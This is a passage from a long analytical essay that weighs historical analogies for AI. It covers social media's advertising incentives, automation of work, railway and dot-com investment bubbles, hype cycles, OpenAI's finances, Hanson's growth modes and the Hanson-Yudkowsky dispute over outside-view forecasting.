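Sanders and Schneier begin with advertising. Early websites had no easy way to collect small payments, and users expected free access, so companies sold advertisements instead. Advertising then gave social media companies a reason to maximise engagement, meaning the time and attention people give to a product. Sanders and Schneier expect AI companies to face pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where users will struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one.

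Advertising led to surveillance because companies can charge more for advertisements when they know more about the people who see them. A personal AI assistant would need even more information about its user than a social network has, and people may trust it as they would a friend.

Their third concern is virality. Social networks show people what they are likely to click on and share, which is often inflammatory or false. AI makes such material cheaper to produce, and can also run thousands of fake accounts that make an opinion look more common than it is.

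Lock-in keeps people on a service they have come to dislike. Someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with friends who stay, just as someone who leaves an AI assistant would lose everything it had stored about them, and perhaps a companion.

Sanders and Schneier's last point is about monopoly. Network effects helped a few social media companies become dominant, and lock-in kept them dominant. Once users couldn't easily leave, the companies could make the product worse for users and more profitable for advertisers. Sanders and Schneier saw the same cycle beginning at OpenAI.

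The parallel is closest for free chatbots. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for it, according to Evans's May 2026 slides, and Newman lists advertising among OpenAI's many plans. The parallel is weaker for the AI agents that programmers use. Newman pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each, and a company that charges by subscription or by use has less need to sell its customers' attention.

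The point about monopoly also conflicts with Evans's prediction that models will become a commodity. Both could be partly right, because an assistant's memory of its user can discourage switching even when rival models are equally good. But a person can leave an assistant without persuading friends to leave too, and a rule that let users transfer their data would remove much of the obstacle. Lock-in should therefore be weaker than it was on Facebook, unless people become attached to a particular assistant.

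In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that governments and users faced the important choices about social media almost 20 years ago, as it became mainstream, but were too optimistic to debate them. Around 2011, many people praised social media for helping democratic uprisings in the Arab world. By 2022, Americans in one survey were blaming it for misinformation and political division. Some effects also can't appear among early users, because they depend on nearly everyone using the product. People are more suspicious of AI, though. In Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common?*, Sanders agrees with the interviewer that social media's harms were harder to imagine at the start than AI's are now.

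### How much harm social media did

The analogy is only as strong as the evidence about social media, which researchers dispute. Some of the best studies find harm. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small average effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Those who did were slightly happier and held less polarised views on political issues, but knew less about the news.

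Other studies found little or no sign of harm. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. After three months, these users spent less time on the platforms but were no less polarised.

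These results are inconclusive. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't measure what happens when a whole society changes how it gets news, and a small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. The college study comes closer to measuring the effect on a community, because whole campuses gained access at about the same time, but early Facebook had no algorithmic feed of short videos.

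Sanders and Schneier's argument is well supported where it concerns business incentives, since companies did collect personal data and compete for attention. It is a much weaker basis for predicting how much damage AI companies will do if they follow the same incentives.

### Software that does the work

Critics of both comparisons object that the web and the smartphone carried people's work, while AI can do the work itself. Email delivered a lawyer's letter, but the lawyer still had to write it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that all earlier technologies were tools for people to use, and that AI is the first that can do work. Time's *AI Changed Work Forever* describes a future company whose employees are fleets of AI agents that design products, write code and negotiate with suppliers while their owner sleeps. If AI develops this way, how people used earlier tools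 may be a poor guide to how many people companies will still need.

Evans replies that machines have been taking over work for 200 years. Some eliminated whole jobs, as Otis's automatic lift, introduced in 1950, did for lift attendants. More often the job changed and survived. In *AI and the automation of work*, Evans writes that typewriters let a clerk produce more than ten times as much text, and that businesses then hired far more clerks. The number of accountants also grew as they got adding machines, mainframes and spreadsheets. In Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), the editor of an academic journal says that the internet changed many of the job's tasks and made it easier to check the articles that authors cite, but did not eliminate the job.

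Evans explains the growth in clerks with the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. The same can happen with labour. Suppose software lets each accountant do ten times as much work and the price of accounting falls to a tenth. The profession grows by half if clients then buy 15 times as much accounting, but shrinks by half if they buy only five times as much.

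However, the argument works only while each extra unit of work still needs some human labour. More steam power required more coal because the engines burned coal. Once the British navy switched its ships to oil, more sailing no longer required more coal. Similarly, if AI could do accounting without accountants, clients could buy more of it without creating more work for accountants.

Evans acknowledged this in 2023. He wrote that if a machine could do anything people can do, without errors, "you don't need the person", but that no such machine existed and analysts should study the machines that did exist. That answer has become weaker. By spring 2026, Newman was describing agents that work for minutes or hours on a single instruction, and engineers who spend hundreds of dollars a day running many at once.

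In his more recent reply, which depends less on what AI can't do, Evans distinguishes a task, such as writing code, from a job, which includes working out what the code should do and who will pay for it. He also points out that AI companies are still hiring, though any company growing that fast would probably hire. Narayanan and Kapoor address software engineering, the hardest case for this side, in an essay that Willison (2026) recommends. They argue that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, even though the profession is unusually well suited to disruption by AI.

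Employment figures are consistent with both views. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, fell 16 percent relative to the least exposed, according to research described in The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* Evans's distinction predicts that junior staff would suffer first, because they often spend their days on well-defined tasks set by someone else. But the figures would look the same if AI were replacing whole jobs and had started with the easiest. The Argument suggests watching how well AI copes with messy situations, where instructions are ambiguous and only the outcome matters. Large job losses would require AI that can pursue a goal under those conditions.

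## The case for comparing AI with investment bubbles and consumer fads

The comparisons with electricity and the web assume that AI will last. Sceptics prefer comparisons with booms that ended badly, but they often confuse two predictions: that AI is a bubble, meaning investors have paid far more than its later earnings will justify, and that it is a fad, meaning most people will stop using it. FitzGerald (2026), in the Irish Times column *I've done some sums*, predicts only that many AI investors could lose their money. Even Eden, whose list of disappointments includes 3D television and the metaverse, doesn't expect AI to be a fad.

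Investors can lose money on something people use for the next century, and people can drop a product that never attracted much speculation.

| | People kept using it | Use collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bubble | British railways, fibre-optic cable | Non-fungible tokens |
| No large bubble | FM radio | 3D television, the Segway scooter |

### The railways outlived the fortunes

In the early 1840s Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. The existing lines paid good dividends, interest rates were low, and promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. Investors could buy shares in a new company for a small deposit, but they had to pay the rest when the company asked for it. In *Boom and Bust* (2020), the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner show that railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. When the companies then began to build, they called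 in the unpaid money. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

Railway construction peaked well after share prices did. B. R. Mitchell's *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth* (1964) puts railway investment at close to 7 percent of national income in 1847, two years after share prices began to fall. Companies had already committed to the work, so heavy spending that year did not show that investors were still confident.

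Promoters built only about two-thirds of the railway lines that Parliament had authorised. Even so, the network reached about 6,000 miles by 1850, and passengers made roughly twice as many journeys that year as in 1845. Track mileage grew faster than the number of journeys, so there were fewer journeys per mile of track. A technology can therefore gain users every year while its owners lose money.

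A crash can also hurt people who never bought a share. When the bank Jay Cooke failed in 1873, after a railway boom in the United States, the crash bankrupted more than a hundred railways and brought on a five-year depression, according to Tiarsmith (2026) in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

### Dot-com shares and dark fibre

In the late 1990s, investors bought shares in almost any company with a website. *Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2019 book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, follows an index of 400 dot-com stocks that rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 percent in nine months. The broader Nasdaq index had lost about 78 percent by October 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018.

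Telephone and cable companies were building the web's physical network at the same time, much of it with borrowed money. Listed American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, about 1.2 percent of US GDP. By 2002 only 2.7 percent of the fibre-optic lines were carrying traffic. That figure slightly overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibre in it, so some spare capacity made sense, and new equipment had let each fibre carry much more data than the builders expected. But prices for carrying data collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

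Web use kept growing through the dot-com crash. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. People who took the crash as proof that the web was a fad were wrong within a few years. But investors who bought the Nasdaq at its peak, expecting the web to change the world, waited almost 18 years to break even.

### Perez's sequence

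The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. She identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century and divided into an installation period and a deployment period. During installation, financiers pay for new infrastructure and many competing experiments, and early successes attract speculators until share prices no longer reflect earnings. A crash then ends the financiers' dominance. A recession usually follows, and governments write new rules for finance and industry. During deployment, established producers direct investment, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy using infrastructure that earlier investors paid for. Britain's railway mania fits this sequence well, since a long Victorian boom followed it. The crash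 of 1929 also fits well, since it came between the first spread of mass production and the growth of the 1950s and 1960s.

Perez had only five cases and could date their stages in hindsight. Information technology has not followed the sequence neatly. The crash of 2000 looked like its turning point, but a larger crash came in 2008, and Perez later described the two as a "double bubble". The sequence is little help with timing if it can include an extra crash eight years later.

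In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez treats AI as part of the information revolution that began in 1971. On that reading, the crash that opens the way to deployment has already happened, and the sequence doesn't require another. Investors sometimes cite Perez for the comforting idea that a golden age will follow an AI crash, but Perez's view of AI doesn't easily support it.

A crash in AI might also leave less of value behind than the railway and fibre crashes did. Railway track and fibre stay useful for decades, so new owners could buy them cheaply from bankrupt companies and run them at a profit. Data-centre buildings and power connections also last, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, are outdated within a few years.

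Skilled people remain useful for longer than chips do. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently"), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in 2026, covers companies since the 1950s. In each period it covers, other companies bought or absorbed between 60 and 83 percent of the AI companies that closed or were sold. Among the founders of Chinese companies that build large language models, 22 percent came from companies in the previous wave of AI, most often in computer vision.

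### Three busts in every four booms

William Gildea, who assembled a much larger set of cases than Perez, studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that involved a physical buildout. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. The full study, *Borrowed Time*, appeared in AI Investment Brief, a publication for professionals who follow the AI economy.

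The 58 percent figure applies only to the booms that went bust. Half of those busts were worse, so a boom picked at random has about a three in eight chance (0.75 × 0.5) of ending in a fall of more than 58 percent. That is still a high risk for anyone with a pension in technology shares.

Two hundred cases are far more than the usual minimum of 20 to 30 for a reference class, but they probably contain less information than 200 independent cases would, because a general crash such as 1929 or 2000 ends many booms at once. The base rate also depends on what counts as a boom. Historians remember booms partly because they crashed, so a class built from remembered booms will contain too many busts.

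The base rate is about share prices, and Warren and Gildea's own examples show that it is a poor guide to use. One is the British bicycle industry of the 1890s. Quinn found in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* (2019) that cycle shares had lost about three-quarters of their peak value by the end of 1898. But the historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old* (2008) that the world has made many more bicycles than cars each year since the late 1960s. The other is American nuclear power in the 1970s, and nuclear plants still produce almost a fifth of US electricity.

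Paul Kedrosky, an investor who has written about AI as a bubble for almost two years, also expects AI to bring both losses and lasting use. His *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026) places AI in a line of infrastructure booms that runs from canals and railways to electrification and fibre. Most of these booms attracted more money than the returns could justify and caused huge losses, though the infrastructure was often useful in the long run.

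Kedrosky also compares bubbles by their causes, and attributes most Western financial bubbles to four forces: government, technology, property and credit. The fibre boom combined technology and property, while the 2008 crisis combined government policy and credit. Kedrosky thinks AI combines all four, which only the railways may have done before, so the boom can grow faster and fail in more ways.

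The four-force framing included government from the start, but in November 2026 Kedrosky acknowledged underestimating how closely AI investment would become tied to government, and how fragile that would make it. For example, Congress was examining chip exports to China that month, and voters in the midterm elections had just backed bans on new data centres. Another weakness is that the framing includes so many possible causes of failure that almost any bad news will seem to confirm it, and it gives no date by which its users should admit they were wrong.

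### Failures that people forget

Before the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, went on sale, its inventor, Dean Kamen, predicted that it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. He expected to sell 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. By the time production stopped in 2020, the company had sold about 140,000, the number Kamen had expected to sell every 14 weeks.

Non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, are digital certificates of ownership, mostly for images. *Dead NFTs* (2023), by the gambling site dappGambl, found that weekly NFT trading had fallen to about 3 percent of its 2021 peak by July 2023, and that 95 percent of the collections it examined had a market value of zero. Facebook renamed itself Meta to pursue the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that Meta's Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users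 and that most visitors did not return after the first month.

Histories of great inventions leave out products that did not last. This survivorship bias makes new technologies look more likely to succeed than they are. To correct it, Edgerton proposes writing history about the technologies people use, which shows that technologies disappear and sometimes come back.

The same bias affects the reassuring claim that bubbles leave something useful behind. Railways and fibre are the standard examples because people kept using them, but NFTs attracted billions of dollars and left very little.

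One way to avoid the bias is to follow every technology on a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The consulting firm Gartner has published such a list every year since 1995. Its "hype cycle" chart places new technologies on a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and rises again to steady use. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared for only one year. Only a handful visibly moved along the curve, and some that later became very important hardly appeared at all.

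The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without these swings. Of those that fall into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten never recover. A forecaster told that a disappointing technology is "just in the trough" should therefore start with about a 40 percent chance that it will recover.

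These figures call for caution because Gartner's entries range from whole fields to minor features of office software, and its analysts choose what to include and where to place it on the curve. The curve also tracks expectations rather than use. Gartner put generative AI near the peak in 2023 and in the trough by 2025, while the number of people using it was still growing.

AI's own history includes a boom that collapsed and one that recovered. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and special computers to run them. Cheaper general-purpose machines then replaced those computers, and government funding shrank. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to Huxiu. Funding for self-driving cars also fell, but it came back. The companies in the study raised $11.1 billion in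 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, when most of the money went to Waymo. Even investors who were right about the technology could choose the wrong company. Cruise, which raised the most in the earlier wave, had lost more than $10 billion by the time its owner gave up on its robotaxis.

### Is use of AI collapsing?

A fad ends when people stop coming back. The best test would follow the same users for months and count how many remain, as the reports on Horizon Worlds did. Weekly user totals are a weaker measure because new users can replace those who leave. Still, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by May 2026, three and a half years after its release, and it would struggle to find that many new users every week if most people tried it once and abandoned it.

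Spending is harder to explain by curiosity. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Businesses account for part of the growth. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI says its annualized sales to businesses have doubled.

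OpenAI's growth then stalled. The company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and its quarter was running nearly 20 percent below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months at one company are much less severe than the collapse of 3D television, but they matter to investors who paid for rapid growth.

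The best remaining argument for the fad comparison is that some use of AI may depend on prices that investors subsidize. Webvan, a dot-com-era online grocer, delivered food at a loss until its money ran out in 2001, and its customers went back to the supermarket. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year and another $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If OpenAI had to raise prices or limit its free service, some users would leave.

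Most probably wouldn't have to. Dina also reports quarterly operating losses of $13.5 billion at OpenAI but only $567 million at Anthropic, so at least one leading company comes fairly close to covering its costs at today's prices. People could also switch to cheaper models. Online grocery shopping returned even after Webvan failed, once other companies had found ways to deliver food for less.

### Can revenue catch up with spending?

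Whether AI is a larger investment boom than the American railways depends on the measure. Tunguz (2025), an investor, compares the railways' peak of 6 percent of GDP with 1.6 percent for AI. Tiarsmith reports that a Brookings Institution paper instead averages investment over many years, and finds 2.24 percent for the railways and a projected 3.22 percent for AI through 2032. The Brookings comparison depends on spending that companies have not yet done and could still cancel.

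Estimates of current spending also differ. The investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $646 billion in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* counts only investment inside the United States, and only the part of computer spending above its earlier trend. That investment equaled about 0.8 percent of GDP in early 2026. The broader figure is more useful for judging how much investors have at risk, while the narrower one is better for estimating how a sudden stop in spending would affect the American economy.

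Heavy spending before any visible gain in productivity is typical of general-purpose technologies, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July, but it is equally typical of bubbles, so it does not settle whether AI is one. It is more useful to ask who bears the risk. Early on, AI companies raised most of their money by selling shares to venture investors, who can wait years for a return. Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, describes a shift towards borrowing across the financial system, and Huxiu puts AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion. Lenders expect payments on schedule, so a borrower whose customers arrive three years late can go bankrupt even if the forecast of demand was otherwise correct. This is roughly what happened to the fibre companies.

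*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) finds that even the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment. Those firms spent $380 billion in 2025 and planned about twice as much for 2026. OpenAI is more exposed because it has promised to buy $750 billion of computing through 2030, which is 15 times its current annual revenue, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

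The economist Servaas Storm concludes that the AI bubble will certainly burst. In a paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argues that $5 trillion of planned data centres can't pay off, because the cost of running AI models is rising faster than revenue and the builders will have to borrow enormous sums.

So far, AI revenue is higher than Storm's argument suggests. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Most past busts came after companies had built far more than customers were paying for, and by this estimate AI companies haven't yet done so. But some of that revenue comes from AI companies like OpenAI that pay for computing partly with investors' money, and it would shrink if the investors withdrew.

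Data centres that companies have committed to but not finished are the larger problem. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 percent a year to cover those due in the next two years, which would bring it to about 2.7 times today's level. That rate equals a little over 4 percent a month, and OpenAI has just had two months of no growth. Other companies may be growing faster, and buyers can still cancel chip orders that Nvidia hasn't delivered, which would protect them at Nvidia's expense.

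Investors have already seen a fall in share prices that resembled a bust. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). The company had just reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. A scandal involving its chief executive and an investigation of its accounts contributed to the fall, so it doesn't reflect opinion of AI alone. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports that by December 1 the shares had recovered to about 34 percent below their peak. The median bust in Gildea's study was a 58 percent fall that took up to three years, while Nvidia's fall took less than two months.

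## The case that no earlier technology is a close match

Electricity, the web and the smartphone all arrived in economies that were already industrial, and none permanently changed how fast the richest economies grow. Some forecasters expect AI to do so, and therefore reject all three comparisons. Some of them still forecast from historical precedents but choose bigger ones, such as the start of farming, the Industrial Revolution or the appearance of human beings. Others think that nothing on record is close enough, and that forecasts about AI have to come from reasoning about causes.

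### Hunting, farming, industry and what might follow

The economist Robin Hanson produced the best-known forecast based on bigger precedents. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses estimates of world output going back to two million BC. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so economists can infer output from population. Hanson found that three growth modes fit the series with an average error of 1.7 percent. In each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval until a much faster way of producing things takes over.

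| Mode | When it became dominant | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's model treats the Industrial Revolution as a slow transition still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years.

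To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would be faster than industry by a similar factor. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of becoming noticeable, such a mode would enlarge the economy by a greater factor than all growth since two million BC.

Hanson linked this arithmetic to AI through a separate argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He asked which invention could affect the whole economy at once. Farming, energy, transport and manufacturing are each too small a share of a rich country's output. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. Hanson expected output to double every week to every month after the change, but his figures give longer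 doubling times. Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives about three weeks to three months.

The larger problem is that the table contains only two transitions between human economies, or three if the growth of brains counts. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the chance that it will fall between two past values is only one in three, since each of the three values is equally likely to be the middle one. With three past values, the chance that it will fall within their range is one in two, and with 20, the usual minimum for a reference class, it would be about 90 percent. The data behind the oldest mode are also very thin, because Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC.

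Hanson tested the model by giving it only the data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. It also put the industrial changeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Since 2000 the model has overestimated growth. It implies that an economy halfway between farming and industry in 2020 should have been growing at about 5.5 percent a year, but world output has grown at roughly 3 percent. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century.

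### Explosive growth and the steady century

Economic theory led Tom Davidson to a similar possibility. His 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, examines whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate.

Before about 1900, a larger economy could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and better technology enlarged the economy again, so growth kept speeding up. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so that extra output no longer produced extra people. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend its revenue on more chips, use them to run more AI workers, and set some of those workers to research.

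Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on how output responds as the economy accumulates machines, including AI workers. In a simple version of such a model,

growth rate = c × K^(α − 1)

where K is the stock of machines, c is a constant and α measures the returns to adding more of them. If α is exactly 1, growth stays constant. If α is 1.1, an economy growing at 3 percent a year will be growing at 6 percent once its stock of machines is a thousand times larger. If α is 0.9, growth will have fallen to 1.5 percent.

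*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this sensitivity its main complaint, treating forecasts like Davidson's as a trivial result of assuming α is high enough. Diminishing returns are common in economics, so an α slightly below 1 is at least as plausible as one slightly above it. This is a good objection to forecasts that growth will accelerate without limit, but a weaker one to forecasts of a temporary burst. If full automation started growth at 30 percent a year and α were 0.9, growth would still be 15 percent after a thousandfold expansion. The initial growth rate depends on how quickly automated factories and data centres could build more of themselves, which α doesn't determine.

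Davidson also argues that even people who distrust all such models should give some probability to growth speeding up again. Growth has sped up enormously over history and nobody fully understands why, so a cautious forecaster wouldn't rule it out.

But caution also supports the opposite forecast. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900, which is also a base rate. Electrification, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during this period. Hanson himself noted in IEEE Spectrum that no single technology had much effect on world growth from 1950 to 2003. A reference class of the past century's major technologies includes no case in which one permanently raised the growth rate of the richest countries.

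Forecasts that ignored slowdowns have also gone wrong. Holden Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that the long record of economic growth could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate growth modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a continuously accelerating curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their forecast.

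Defenders of the longer view reply that growth also looked steady before earlier transitions. A European farmer in 1500 could have pointed to thousands of years in which nothing had raised growth for long. David Roodman, in an analysis for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment, though he doesn't claim that the current slowdown must.

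The estimated chance of another transition depends heavily on whether forecasters count years or doublings of the economy. Two transitions in about 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, or about a 0.2 percent chance in any decade. Hanson preferred to count doublings, on the theory that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode of growth. Output doubled nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and by 2008 it had already doubled ten times under industry, so by this count the next transition is overdue. Both calculations use the same history, so to choose between them a forecaster needs a theory of what causes transitions, which is an inside view.

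### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks forecasters should abandon the outside view here. He and Hanson have argued about it for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs many cases produced by much the same process. He argued that analogies don't meet this standard and that people tend to pick them after deciding what they want to conclude. Hanson answered that forecasters can do statistics on any set of cases, and that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement."

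Yudkowsky's fullest statement is *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts the results of the experiments on planning. In one of them, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline, so a student who used that record would have made an excellent forecast. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many others drawn.

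AI does not belong to a set of closely similar cases. One online commenter classed the idea of self-improving AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with new growth modes. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens with AI, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class they had chosen. Yudkowsky objects that people say "outside view" as if it ended the discussion, when they have yet to show that their class is the right one.

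Yudkowsky prefers to reason from causes, even if the conclusions are vague. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he predicted a speed-up of some kind but declined to extend Hanson's graph to get a number.

Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 essay that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He regards the inside and outside views as two ends of a range. In his view, everyone reasons with abstractions, which should be judged by how well past use supports them. "Farming" and "output" have long records in economics, much longer than those of "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and Hanson asked Yudkowsky to show how well others had forecast with the latter two.

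His deeper worry is that detailed stories make people overconfident. In a blog post, he described working on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he became sure that many pieces were missing, because he thought he had ruled out every possible place for the ones he held, but only one was missing. The post quotes Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who warned in 1993 that the most plausible scenario is often not the most likely outcome. They also reported that people who say they are 99 percent sure are right only about 80 percent of the time.

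Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about reference classes, since the outside view provides no way to decide whether AI belongs with farming or with failed prophecies. Hanson's own record supports Yudkowsky here. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson drew partly on an outside view of progress in the field to estimate that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and AI has since advanced much faster than that implied. But Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will at some point speed up sharply gives no date or size, so it is hard to prove wrong and of little use to anyone planning a pension system.

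### Machines that do the thinking

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much more specific forecast from causes. It mainly argues that earlier technologies amplified human thought, whereas AI replaces it. Educating another scientist takes more than 20 years, while a company can copy an AI model in minutes. The company can also put the copies to work on AI research, so that each generation of models helps build the next. Electricity has no equivalent to this recursive self-improvement. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching this kind of self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

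The scenario does allow for delays. At one point its fictional AI company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its research goes only four times as fast. Faster coding brings diminishing returns, and other parts of the research limit overall progress. AI already speeds up some work at real laboratories, though researchers disagree about how much.

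Machines have been replacing human work for centuries without any explosion in growth, so anyone who predicts one from AI has to explain why this time would differ. Hanson offers an explanation in his IEEE Spectrum article, where he pictures all tasks as a landscape partly covered by sea. The tasks at which people are furthest ahead of machines are on the highest ground, and the tasks that machines do better are underwater. The water rises as machines improve, which often makes the tasks still on dry land more valuable. When machines began to mass-produce cars, for example, car designers earned more because each design mattered more. But if a large share of human jobs lies on a plateau, a small further rise will flood nearly all of them at once. Growth could then speed up because companies can build machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones.

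Hanson expected machines to take over most tasks at about the same time, because he thought the first machines able to do so would be computer copies of human brains, about as good as people at most tasks. Today's language models have much more uneven abilities. They can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, yet they struggle with work that an office junior finds easy. AI may therefore take over a few tasks at a time, which is closer to what happened with earlier machines. So even if AI replaces thought, the change could be sudden or gradual, depending on how soon AI gets good at the tasks it now does badly.

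Critics of *AI 2027* make the same complaint that Hanson made about Yudkowsky's detailed stories. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it masterful at making one nightmare vivid but finds no serious analysis of the alternatives. A story with seven steps, each 80 percent likely once the one before it has happened, has only a 21 percent chance of coming true as told. AI could still replace human researchers by another route or at a later date, so the low figure doesn't refute the causal claim. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, allows for both in *My AI Opinions*. He mentions a shortage of computing power around 2028 as a possible obstacle. He also keeps some probability on dates after 2045, partly in case he is wrong about everything and partly out of respect for the outside view of people who regard AI as a normal technology.

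### Stories whose endings we know

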